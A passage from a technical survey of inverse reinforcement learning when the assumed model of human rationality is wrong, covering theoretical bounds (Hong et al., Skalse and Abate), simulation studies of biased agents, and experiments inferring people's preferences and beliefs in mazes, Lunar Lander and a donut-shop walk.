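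Hong and colleagues explain log-concavity intuitively as the condition that if raising the value of chocolate makes someone choose vanilla less often, raising it further must not make them choose vanilla more often. The condition fails even in a nine-cell maze where moving up is best if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who sees the agent move up can't tell which of the two ranges θ is in.

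The bound also depends on c, the smallest curvature over all the values that the observer considers possible, so a wide range of possible values makes the bound weak. In a Boltzmann choice between two options with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one of them. It is 0.25 for a person who chooses each option half the time and 0.01 for a person who chooses the same option 99% of the time. If the canteen observer allows values of cake between −2 and 2, c is about 0.105 and 2/c is about 19. With the short-sighted customer's divergence of 0.74, the theorem limits the squared error to 14. The actual squared error is 6.8 and the largest possible within that range is 16, so the bound is correct but rules out little.

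Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for two particular biases, false beliefs about how the world works and short-sightedness. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the bias, but the factor can be very large. For false beliefs it is 75,000 with five actions, a largest reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, so an error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities gives a bound of 750. A model that guesses evenly among five actions never has a divergence above about 1.6. The divergence therefore disappears as the bias does, but the bounds are too loose to show how large it will be for a realistic bias.

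### Mazes, a lunar lander and ten players

The experiments are more informative about typical errors. Hong and colleagues simulated agents in three mazes of 8 by 4 cells. An agent could try to reach a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and it got nothing if it fell into lava. On 30% of moves it slipped in a direction it had not chosen. The observer knew everything except the goal's value, which it estimated from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. It assumed the agent was noisily optimal.

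Some agents underestimated the chance of slipping and headed past the lava to the goal. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. In all three mazes, the error in the inferred value grew with the KL divergence, but less than proportionally. In one maze, both the error and the divergence grew faster with the size of the false belief about slipping than in the others, so the divergence predicted the error better than the size of the false belief did.

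Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Here θ was the horizontal position of the pad. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly their engines accelerated the craft, and others had not finished learning to fly. The researchers ran each test on ten samples, each giving the observer 10,000 observations.

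Ten people then played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was not in the middle. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the players' combined play and treated it as the true human planner. They gave the observer a series of models that mixed this program with a near-optimal pilot. The more weight a model gave to the human program, the smaller the divergence and the smaller the error in the inferred position. A small error in the model never led to a very wrong answer.

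This is good evidence for the refinement view in tasks of this kind. But the unknown was a single number in every test, and in the mazes its range of 1 to 4 excluded the possibility that the agent disliked the goal. The researchers also knew where the players were trying to land, so they could measure how people with a known goal behave. Nobody can build a model that way for a person whose goals they are trying to infer.

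### Which mistakes each standard model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023) ask which errors in an assumed rationality model do no harm, placing no restriction on the reward function. An assumed model is *robust* to a person's real planner if every reward function an observer could use it to infer from the person's behaviour is equivalent to the true one. The model must also be able to explain anything the person might do, and when the model is correct, the reward functions inferred with it must be equivalent to the true one. They use two standards of equivalence. Two reward functions are equivalent on the weaker standard if they have the same optimal policies, and on the stricter one if they rank all policies in the same order.

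The optimal-choice model, which assumes that people make no mistakes, tolerates no error on either standard. The Boltzmann model does much better on the weaker standard, where it tolerates exactly those planners that give every action some probability and the best actions the highest. For example, if a driver's best route is the back road, an observer who assumes the Boltzmann model will conclude that it is best whether the driver takes it on 55% of evenings or 95%, even if the model's exponential formula is quite wrong about how that share depends on the stakes.

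The theorem covers careless people but not people who are systematically biased towards a worse choice, such as the short-sighted canteen customer. It also excludes people who follow the maximum causal entropy model, since they may prefer a worse route if it leaves more options open.

Under the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β, and only if β is the same in every state. Suppose a commuter gains 1 by taking the better of two routes in the morning, when alert (β = 2), and 1.5 by taking the better one in the evening, when tired (β = 0.5). An observer who assumes β = 1 for both trips infers gains of 2 and 0.75. The observer still identifies the better route each time, but an assistant that uses these estimates and can help with only one trip will choose the morning, when less is at stake. By the same standard, the maximum causal entropy model tolerates only a wrong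 weight α.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor γ or wrong transition probabilities, even by the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate found the discount-factor result surprising because researchers usually choose γ somewhat arbitrarily. They add in their 2024 paper that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

### A discount factor that is wrong by 0.01

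The proof uses potential shaping, whose terms cancel only if the observer calculates them with the person's own discount factor. Any other discount factor leaves a remainder proportional to the potential Φ, and if Φ is large enough, this remainder can outweigh everything the person cares about.

In Marek's case, a tidy evening is worth x = 2, the effort of cleaning is c = 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so cleaning is better for him by 0.8. The observer assumes a discount factor of 0.89 and so accepts any x and c for which 0.89x − c = 0.8. One solution, x = 2 and c = 0.98, is close to the true values.

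Another is x = −100 and c = −89.8. On this account, Marek detests a tidy flat but enjoys cleaning so much that he usually does it anyway. This fits his behaviour perfectly at a discount factor of 0.89. At his real discount factor of 0.9, the advantage of cleaning over relaxing is 0.9 × (−100) + 89.8 = −0.2, so he should relax. An assistant that learned this reward function and planned with γ = 0.9 would have him relax every evening. Starting from a tidy flat, he would lose 8 by his own values.

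With the right discount factor, every x and c that fitted his behaviour would have implied that he should clean, so the ambiguity about their values would have been harmless. It does harm only because the assumed discount factor is wrong. The assistant would do no harm in the same flat if it planned with the same wrong γ of 0.89, because the two errors would cancel. This helps to explain why IRL can work well for imitation even when its assumptions are false.

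In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a discount factor close to the true one would yield optimal policies similar to the true ones, but left the question for later work. Marek's example suggests a problem. If the error in γ is 0.001 instead of 0.01, the observer can still reach the same wrong conclusion, but only when x is below −800. Smaller errors require more extreme values of x, and the model allows them.

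### The distance between two reward functions

Skalse and Abate needed a distance between reward functions to make "similar" precise. The ordinary distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding rewards, is misleading. In the two accounts of Marek that fit at γ = 0.9, he either wants a tidy flat, with rewards (1, 2, −1, 0), or enjoys cleaning, with rewards (0.8, 0, 0.8, 0). These reward functions are 2.7 apart, although they rank all policies in the same order. The reward functions (0.1, 0, 0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0, −0.1, 0) are only 0.28 apart, although they rank all policies in opposite orders.

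The *STARC distance*, which Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the differences that don't matter before comparing. It takes three steps:

1. Replace each reward function by the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and redistribution.
2. Scale the results to length 1, unless they are zero.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between them.

The distance ranges from 0, when the reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in exactly opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart, which is also the distance between any reward function and one that ranks all policies equally. The distance is 0 for the two accounts of Marek and 1 for the small reward functions with opposite signs.

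The STARC distance between two reward functions also bounds regret from above and below. Suppose that someone changes a policy in a way that improves it according to the first function. The greatest loss this can cause according to the second, as a share of the gap between the second's best and worst policies, is at most a fixed multiple of the STARC distance and at least a smaller fixed multiple of it. A large distance therefore means that some such change causes a large loss.

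The 2024 paper uses this measure to answer the question that the earlier one left open. However small the error in the discount factor, some pairs of true and inferred reward functions are about 0.5 or more apart. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next. The same holds for any error in the transition probabilities, even one confined to a single action in a single state.

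Skalse and Abate illustrate the second case with a robot on a grid. On a slippery floor, a robot that tries to go right is equally likely to move right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both give an average of 1 for trying to go right. Moves to the left work the same way, with the signs of the rewards flipped. The two reward functions therefore produce the same behaviour on this floor, and an observer who knows it is slippery cannot tell them apart by watching the robot there. On a dry floor, where the robot always moves where it intends, the first reward function favours going right and the second favours going left. An observer who wrongly believes the floor is dry therefore treats them as opposites, although the robot behaves the same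 under both.

The paper also considers arbitrary small changes in observed behaviour, such as those from estimating a policy from a limited sample. If small changes in the reward function produce only small changes in the behaviour a model predicts, as in the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, then some small change in observed behaviour makes the inferred reward function almost the opposite. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a canteen customer who chooses cake on 51% of days values it at 0.04, and one who chooses it on 49% of days values it at −0.04. The STARC distance between these values is 1.

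Excluding people who care about almost nothing doesn't avoid this, because strong wants can cancel out. Suppose Marek values a tidy flat at 2. If he values the effort of cleaning at −1.79, he cleans on just over half of evenings, and if he values it at −1.81, on just under half. The two reward functions rank all policies in opposite orders.

This result is less alarming than it sounds, because STARC measures loss relative to what is at stake, and a person who is almost indifferent has very little at stake. If an assistant made the wrong choice for Marek every evening, he would lose 0.1 in total. The result for the discount factor is more serious, because he lost 8 from the wrong choice.

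### Why the two groups disagree

The proofs are compatible because they start from different assumptions about what the observer already knows. Suppose the observer uses the wrong discount factor of 0.89 but knows that cleaning gives Marek a reward of exactly −1. Then 0.89x − 1 = 0.8 has only one solution, x = 2.02, and the error is negligible. Hong and colleagues study this kind of case. If the observer has to infer both x and the reward for cleaning, x = −100 becomes possible, and the results of Skalse and Abate apply.

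Hong and colleagues assume that correctly modelled data would single out one θ, and they treat this as separate from sensitivity to a wrong model. Skalse and Abate reply that most real tasks violate the assumption, and they call strong log-concavity an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined. The two assumptions are closely related. If the reward function has a free parameter for every state and action, potential shaping changes θ without changing the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational person. The log-probabilities of that person's actions therefore stay constant in that direction, whereas strong log-concavity requires them to curve downwards. This makes c zero and the bound infinite, so the positive theorem doesn't limit the error in θ.

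Restricting the possible reward functions can restore the guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that suitable restrictions might remove their counterexamples, but the true reward function must still be among those allowed. In Marek's case it was not, because the economist set the value of relaxing to 0.

The disagreement about distance is less one-sided than Skalse and Abate suggest. They are right that ordinary distance can be large between equivalent reward functions and small between opposite ones. But the STARC distance depends on a particular environment and discount factor. It is 0 between wanting a tidy flat and enjoying cleaning, although the difference matters a great deal once the landlord hires a cleaner. Hong and colleagues compared parameters directly because the learned reward function may be used in an unknown environment, and some environments magnify even a small difference.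 Their choice also makes sense when the parameter has a clear meaning, such as the position of a landing pad.

The groups also use different standards of success. Skalse and Abate count a model as failing if it gives a bad answer for one possible reward function, even if it does well for almost all the others. Hong and colleagues limit the average error over the records that one person might produce. We can't learn from either result how often bad cases occur among real people with ordinary values. To address this, Skalse and Abate suggest proving robustness for a set of likely reward functions, such as simple ones. If the true reward function is in that set with 95% probability, and the learning algorithm also chooses from it, the guarantee holds with at least 95% probability. Simulations can estimate typical errors more directly. According to Skalse and Abate, simulations by Chan and colleagues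 (2021) confirmed that wrong models can cause large errors, which shrink as the models improve.

The positive results support using a slightly wrong model when a few meaningful parameters are unknown, the data determine them, and tests on people with known goals show that the model predicts well. They don't support reading a person's values from a flexible reward function just because it reproduces the person's choices. For that use, Skalse and Abate recommend examining the learned reward function, combining behaviour with other data, and using planning methods that allow for errors in the reward. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could make a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

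## Simulations in which the true values are known

A proof can establish how large the error in an inference could be, but not how large it usually is. To measure the usual error, researchers have to compare inferred values with true ones, and the true values of real people are unknown. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) points out that asking people for their reward functions would not solve this, because researchers would have to assume which biases had affected the answers and might not notice if they were wrong. Researchers also can't choose which biases a person has, and real people have several at once.

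In a simulation, the experimenter writes both the reward function and the planner, generates behaviour from them, and gives only the behaviour to the inference algorithm. The experimenter can then measure the error by comparing the inferred reward function with the true one. Simulations can't show which biases real people have or how strong those biases are. A method that works on simulated people may still fail on real ones, but one that fails even on simulated people who fit its assumptions is unlikely to do better on anyone else.

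### Learning the planner instead of assuming it

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn people's biases from data, instead of having researchers specify them. Their simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Moves sometimes took a person sideways instead of in the chosen direction.

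An exact planner for such a grid can use *value iteration*. It starts with a guess at the value V of every square and repeatedly applies the *Bellman update*:

V(s) ← max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′))

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, and r is the reward for that step. The new value of a square is the value of its best move. Each update spreads information about a reward one step further from its source. Shah and colleagues used a network whose layers imitate ten of these updates. Training can change the weights, so the network can learn to plan as a biased person would.

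Since some planner fits any behaviour with any values, they needed assumptions:

- **Shared planning.** The person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar tasks. One network therefore has to account for behaviour in thousands of grids.
- **Near-optimality.** The person is close to optimal.
- **Some known rewards.** The observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

The assumption of shared planning is not enough on its own, because someone who minimises −R in every grid behaves exactly like someone who maximises R. Each of the two algorithms therefore adds one of the other assumptions.

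*Algorithm 1* trains the network on 7,000 grids for which it has both the rewards and the person's policy. It then freezes the network and adjusts the rewards in 1,000 other grids until the network's output matches what the person did there.

*Algorithm 2* has no known rewards and relies on near-optimality:

1. Generate random grids, calculate the optimal policy for each, and train the network to imitate these policies.
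2. Hold the network fixed and make a first estimate of the rewards behind the person's 8,000 policies.
3. Adjust the network and the rewards together until they reproduce those policies.

The assumption that behaviour is near-optimal affects only the starting point, which is an optimal planner. Shah and colleagues hoped that small adjustments would make this planner slightly biased rather than turn it into its opposite.

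The simulations included an optimal person and five biased ones. A *naive* hyperbolic discounter sets off for a large reward but stops at a smaller one on the way. A *sophisticated* one foresees the temptation and takes a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. An overconfident person underestimates the chance of slipping, an underconfident one overestimates it, and a short-sighted one plans only a few moves ahead. Each of the six also had a version that chose actions by the Boltzmann rule, which makes twelve simulated people.

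The score was the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred rewards. For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate optimal or Boltzmann-rational people and used it without further learning. They also tried an exact planner, a smoothed form of value iteration that assumes near-optimal behaviour. These are the averages over their results for individual simulated people:

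| Method | Six without random choices | Six with Boltzmann choices | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 (some known rewards) | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2 (starts near-optimal) | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Network that assumes optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Exact near-optimal planner | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

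Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming either optimality or Boltzmann rationality, but most of the gain came from handling random choices. Five out of six simulated people who made no random choices had a systematic bias, but for this group the learned planners did no better than the network that assumed optimality. Learning helped most with the noisy hyperbolic discounters, for whom Algorithm 1 scored about 99% and the Boltzmann assumption about 76%. Algorithm 2, which did not use known rewards, also scored about 76%.

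The score explains part of this. In a December 2020 interview with Filan, Shah said that in these grids it mostly mattered whether the algorithm found the square with the highest reward. A biased person who eventually reaches that square reveals where it is, even if they take an odd route.

For the optimal person, the exact planner scored 98.1%, against 86.9% for Algorithm 1 and 88.5% for Algorithm 2, which both used a learned network instead. It also beat both algorithms on every biased person who made no random choices, although it wrongly modelled them as near-optimal. Shah and colleagues concluded that replacing an exact planner with a learned one lost much more than learning the bias gained. Their table supports this only for people who made no random choices. The exact planner scored 8.7% on the noisy version of the optimal person, and they report no results for an exact planner fitted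 to noisy people.

This loss is a limitation of one small network from 2019. Shah told Filan he thought the network's horizon was too short for it to represent optimal planning. He and his colleagues expected better learned planners to reduce the loss, but better planners would not remove the need for the assumptions.

Training the network and rewards jointly without the near-optimal starting point scored 2.6%, about what random rewards would score. The score was the same for all twelve people, which suggests the inferred rewards hardly depended on whose behaviour the algorithm was given. Yet this version predicted behaviour best. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72% of the optimal person's moves, against 62% for Algorithm 1 and 64% for Algorithm 2. The exact planner, with by far the best rewards, predicted only 26%, although high accuracy is difficult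 because a square often has several equally good moves.

In research on real people, prediction is often the only available test of inferred rewards. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, inferred rewards from people playing a road-crossing game and a driving game. Their model, which lets the planning horizon vary with the situation, raised the share of correctly predicted actions from 55% to 65% in one game and from 63% to 72% in the other. This is good evidence that the model describes the players' behaviour better, but weaker evidence that its rewards are closer to what the players wanted.

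By the time of the interview, Shah was less enthusiastic about the project. He said learning the biases had helped only a little, and he was surprised that knowing the rewards in most of the tasks had added so little more. He was not convinced the paper would matter for aligning very capable AI. He expected a helpful system to learn what people want mainly by asking, reading and checking its plans with them, and observed behaviour to be only a small part of the evidence. He still thought such a system would have to allow for human biases at some point.

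Shah had come to view the Boltzmann model more favourably. He said a model of people should give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, and that the Boltzmann rule is a sensible way to do both. It handles systematic errors badly, though. If someone makes the same mistake every time, the model can keep the true values only by treating each mistake as a separate piece of bad luck, so it tends to infer that the person wanted the outcome. When Shah gave eating cake as an example, Filan objected that the same person also wears a seat belt, which shows that they care about staying alive. Shah replied that an observer who assumes perfect optimality could conclude that the person minds dying in a car crash but doesn't mind dying from the effects of eating cake.

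### Mistakes that reveal more

Shah and colleagues had to learn the biases as well as the values. Chan and colleagues asked what an observer could infer if the bias were already known. They described each bias as a change to one part of the Bellman update:

| Part of the update | Bias | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Noisy choice | Replace the maximum with an average weighted by the Boltzmann rule |
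| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Raise each probability to the power n and rescale |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Multiply each probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome) and rescale |
| Reward | Loss aversion | Compress gains and losses logarithmically and multiply losses by c |
| Sum of present and future reward | Caring only about the peak | Replace the sum with a maximum |
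| Discounting | Short-sightedness | Lower γ, or stop after h updates |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Divide the total by 1 + k × future value |

For example, with n = 2, the driver choosing between the motorway and the back road acts as if the chance of a clear motorway were 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84 instead of 0.7. The motorway then seems worth 5.46, compared with 5.40 for the back road, so the driver takes the motorway every evening even though it is the worse route. An observer who assumes optimal choice would conclude that the driver minds jams less than the driver actually does.

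In their main test, Chan and colleagues generated 20 random tasks with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible sizes, which gave 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew the bias and its strength and calculated the exact probability of each reward function after seeing up to 30 steps. They measured error by the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the true reward function.

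With enough data, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the observer inferred the rewards better from a biased person than from a fully rational one. Optimism with ω = 3.16 did best. The statistical test compared the best setting of each bias with rationality, so it doesn't show that biased people are usually more informative. Many settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones.

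A bias can make a person's values easier to infer, for the same reason that Marek's occasional lapses reveal more than cleaning every evening would. Chan and colleagues prove this for a choice between an option worth 0 and one worth θ, where θ is a whole number from 1 up to some limit. A rational person's choices reveal nothing about θ, while the complete policy of a Boltzmann-rational person reveals it exactly. A finite record reveals less, because telling θ = 9 from θ = 10 at β = 1 means distinguishing one slip in about 8,100 choices from one in about 22,000.

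#### The short-sighted walker

Short-sighted people's behaviour can reveal their values even when their choices aren't random. Chan and colleagues use a slippery grid of 5 by 5 squares with holes and two prizes, each worth between 0 and 4. A rational person takes a detour around a hole to reach a prize worth 4, whether the other prize is worth 1 or 0. A short-sighted person goes for the other prize if it is worth 1, so their behaviour shows which value it has.

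In a simplified version, nobody slips, each trip ends at the first prize, and γ = 0.99. Each prize can be worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gives 25 combinations. The true values are 4 for the large prize and 1 for the small one. The first trip starts three moves from the small prize and eight from the large one. The second starts from another square, three moves from the small prize and four from the large one.

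A rational person walks to the large prize on both trips. The observer learns that it is worth more than the small one, which leaves 10 combinations. A person who looks only five moves ahead walks to the small prize on the first trip, because the large one is more than five moves away, and to the large prize on the second. If the observer knows about the five-move limit, they learn from the first trip that the small prize is worth something and from the second that it is worth less than the large one, which leaves 6 combinations.

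Now suppose the observer wrongly assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 10. On the first trip the large prize is worth 4 × 0.99⁸ ≈ 3.69 and the small one 0.97, so the observer expects a person with the true values to choose the small prize, giving up 2.72, only once in about 650 billion trips. If all 25 combinations were equally likely at the start, seeing this choice lowers the probability of the true one from 4% to about one in nine trillion. After the second trip, the observer concludes that the prizes are worth the same. An assistant that relied on this conclusion would send the person to the nearer prize on the first trip, and the person would lose 2.72.

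#### A wrong model in random tasks and on the road

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in their random tasks. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 increased the observer's log loss far more than changing from one correctly modelled bias to another, and the loss could be higher than if the observer had made no inference. Log loss is very high for confident mistakes, so these results show that the observer's beliefs were wrong but not how much an assistant would lose by acting on them.

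They then simulated a driver who wants to merge between two slower cars while keeping to a target speed. The observer knew everything, including how many steps ahead the driver planned, except how much the driver cared about speed, which had four possible values. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four values led to similar driving, and the observer's log loss was 1.383, almost the same as for a uniform guess among the four (ln 4 ≈ 1.386). When the driver planned three steps ahead, the log loss fell to 0.690. In that case, a driver who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, so the observer could tell roughly whether the value was in the upper or lower half of the range.

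A method that estimates the weights of all the driver's goals also did better with short-sighted drivers. The *cosine similarity* between the true and estimated weights, which is 1 when they are in the same proportions, was 0.999 for a horizon of three and 0.350 for a horizon of seven. But a car that planned with the poor estimate still achieved 86% of the best possible return, compared with 94% for the good one. The estimation started from the true weights, which nobody would know in practice. Here too, assuming Boltzmann rationality did much more harm than the bias itself.

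In many cases, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did an observer who modelled a limited horizon as heavy discounting, or the reverse. These results, like Hong and colleagues' tests, support the refinement view. But in the random tasks the observer chose among 64 reward functions that rewarded three known states, which left little room for the ambiguities that Skalse and Abate exploit.

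### Options the person never considered

An observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

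The error is not always harmful. Suppose the shopper did buy the best packet in the shop. If the robot wrongly thinks they also looked at and rejected some worse packets, it draws a true conclusion that they never gave evidence for. If the robot overlooks some packets that they did reject, it learns less than it could have. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel out on average if the person would pick the same option from either set and confusing set X with set Y is as likely as the reverse. Swapping the real and assumed sets then turns every loss into an equal gain. In their simulations, the mean regret was 0.04 when the robot's set was too small and −0.04 when it was too large. They measured regret against a robot that knew the real options, so a lucky error can make it negative.

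The harmful case arises when the person has only poor options and the robot assumes that better ones were available. Suppose someone crossing a field of lava knows only two routes, with five and six squares of lava, and takes the one with five. The robot assumes the available routes had five, two and no squares of lava. It considers two hypotheses, that each square of lava is worth −1 or +1 to the person, and assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. The choice then favours the hypothesis that the person likes lava by 160 to 1, whereas with the correct options it would favour the hypothesis that they dislike it by 2.7 to 1.

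In Freedman and colleagues' simulations on grids with lava, this type of error had a mean regret of 2.06 and a maximum of 24.7. Regret never exceeded 1.7 for the related types, in which the robot's option set also included everything the person considered or the person had the best option available. The median regret was zero for every type, so a few cases with very high regret account for the high mean. Each type had only 24 simulated cases, and most of the option sets were random.

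Freedman and colleagues also tried one plausible bias. People may assume that a route has to end at the "goal", although for the robot the goal is only one of several features of the grid. The simulated person therefore never considered a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere, and instead showed the robot a long route through lava, which led to a regret of 0.67. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming that people had many options, because this makes the worst type of error less likely. But that policy can also lead to mistakes, as in the peanut shopper example, where the robot assumed one option too many.

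### Agents that forget

These studies date from 2019 to 2021 and use small tasks. Later simulations model the person's thinking in more detail. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) simulates a person who has a failing memory but otherwise acts sensibly. The task is a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm of the T holds the reward, so the person has to look at it, remember it and walk to the matching arm. At every step, each stored memory of the object disappears with probability θ.

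The behaviour changes with θ in recognisable ways. With perfect memory, the person looks once and walks to the correct arm. At θ = 0.4 they look for longer, and at θ = 0.7 they turn back to check again. At θ = 1 they pick an arm at random without looking.

The observer sees the person's moves but not their memory. The algorithm keeps many candidate values of θ, each with several guesses at what the person currently remembers, and gives more weight to candidates that make the latest move more probable. In one run with a true value of 0.4, both 0.4 and 0.6 seemed plausible for a while, because different memory limits can lead to similar moves. After 100 steps, the average error in the estimate of θ across all runs was 0.009. Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the person of what they had seen, or tell them where to go. It rarely interrupted people with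 good memories, reminded moderately forgetful ones, and told those who would immediately forget a reminder where to go.

This result is better than the one Shah and colleagues obtained, but the problem was different. The algorithm was given the rules of the maze, the way memories fade and what the person wanted, and only had to infer the memory limit and the resulting beliefs. Someone at θ = 1 who picks an arm at random behaves just like a person with a perfect memory who doesn't care which arm they reach. Zhu and colleagues' assistant gives this person directions because its designers specified that the person wants the reward.

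## Experiments with human subjects

Zhu and colleagues could tell whether a simulated person was forgetful or indifferent because they had written that person's values into the simulation. With real people, researchers need another way to judge whether an inference is right. One option is to ask other people what someone seems to want. Most experimenters instead assign participants a goal, such as the score in a game, and use it as the true reward function.

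### A walk past the donut shop

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) wrote an algorithm that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and susceptibility to temptation together. They tested it by checking whether people drew the same conclusions from the same behaviour.

In the main example, Alice and Beth both walk to lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a donut shop and she eats there instead. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop and eats at the café. Evans and colleagues explain both walks by hyperbolic discounting, which gives an outcome d steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kd). Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later.

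Suppose that k = 1. A donut is worth 8 on arrival and −6 a step later, and a café meal is worth 3 on arrival and 3 a step later. The donut shop is six steps from the start. The café is eight steps away by the short route and ten by the long one.

| Option | Without discounting | Seen from the start | Seen one step before the donut shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut shop on the short route | 8 − 6 = 2 | 8/7 − 6/8 = 0.39 | 8/2 − 6/3 = 2.00 |
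| Café by the short route | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3/9 + 3/10 = 0.63 | 3/4 + 3/5 = 1.35 |
| Café by the long route | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3/11 + 3/12 = 0.52 | – |

Alice is a naive discounter, like some of the simulated people in Shah and colleagues' grids. At the start the café looks better to her, so she takes the short route, but near the donut shop the donut looks better and she goes in. Beth has the same values but is sophisticated. She knows that she would end up with a donut if she took the short route. At the start, the donut seems worth only 0.39 to her and the long route seems worth 0.52, so she takes the long route.

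The algorithm starts with many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount strength k, randomness and type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting), all equally likely, and gives more weight to those that make the observed steps more probable. A second, identical donut shop stands nearer to the start, so a person who just wanted a donut would have gone there. That leaves two main explanations for Alice's route: either she chooses very randomly or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donut, since she set out for the café, but not much more. If each of the café's rewards had been 5 instead of 3, the café would have seemed worth 2.25 when she was one step from the donut shop, and she would have walked past the shop.

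Beth may also have chosen her route because she was misinformed. There is a noodle shop, which is closed. If she believed it was open, she may have been heading there and settled for the café.

Evans and colleagues then showed such routes to people. In the first experiment, 120 participants learned that the walker knew the area and had gone to the café twice before. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. Temptation got the highest rating for Alice's route, and avoiding temptation got the highest for Beth's, ahead of explanations such as a wish for variety.

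In the second experiment, participants had no background information and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for a route like Alice's and 40 for one like Beth's. The three most likely types of explanation were the same for the algorithm and the participants. Both ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation, because temptation explains these routes only if the values fall within a narrow range.

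In the third experiment, 50 people saw the walker eat lunch twice at a donut shop and once at the café, which the walker reached by Beth's long route. The algorithm gave a probability of 59% that the walker preferred the café, whereas a model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts. Of the participants, 54% thought the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues report a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but the usual 95% margin for a simple share of 50 people is about 14. Both margins are consistent with an even split. Still, the result shows that many people don't just count choices when they judge what someone prefers.

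The subjects in these experiments were observers, and the researchers drew the routes, such as one past a donut shop. Because the drawn figures had no values of their own, the experiments could not test whether the inferred values were correct. The agreement between the algorithm and the observers is good evidence that the algorithm makes assumptions about temptation and false belief that people also make about one another, and it shows that the algorithm's decompositions are reasonable in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

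Agreement between the algorithm and the participants doesn't prove what a real walker wants. A real Alice might have taken the same route because she remembered on the way that she had already eaten at the café twice that week and wanted a change. Participants thought temptation more plausible than variety because of what they believe about people in general, and if they are wrong about Alice, an algorithm with the same assumptions is wrong too. Evans and colleagues assume that people are expert judges of preferences in simple, familiar situations, and they say that finding a standard other than human judgement is a priority for further work.

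### Players with the wrong physics

Participants' mistakes are easier to study when the experimenter assigns the goal. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues also used. Players had to land between two flags without crashing or flying out of bounds. Reddy and colleagues took the game's scoring as the players' reward function and asked what the players must believe about the game's physics for their moves to make sense.

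They used the maximum causal entropy model, with

Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) × (R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′))

As before, T gives the probability of each next state. Ordinary IRL sets T to the real physics and searches for the reward function R. Reddy and colleagues instead fixed R and searched for the T that made the players' moves most probable. They call this T the player's *internal dynamics*.

This search has its own identification problem. If a player has only tried to reach one landing site, we can explain the moves by a belief that every button leads straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore used nine landing sites and required a single T to explain the moves toward all of them. They also restricted T to mixtures of 100 sampled versions of the game's physics.

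The best fit was a game that runs more slowly than the real one. Players acted as if they had more time and faced weaker forces, and so they often crashed. The researchers then built an assistant that works out where the player expects a button press to take the craft and chooses the action that will actually take it there. Each participant played 45 rounds with the assistant and 45 without it, in an order that varied between participants. With the assistant, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for each), and the craft's average speed fell by 30%. Players also rated whether their intended actions were carried out on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 2.75 without the assistant and 5.25 with it.

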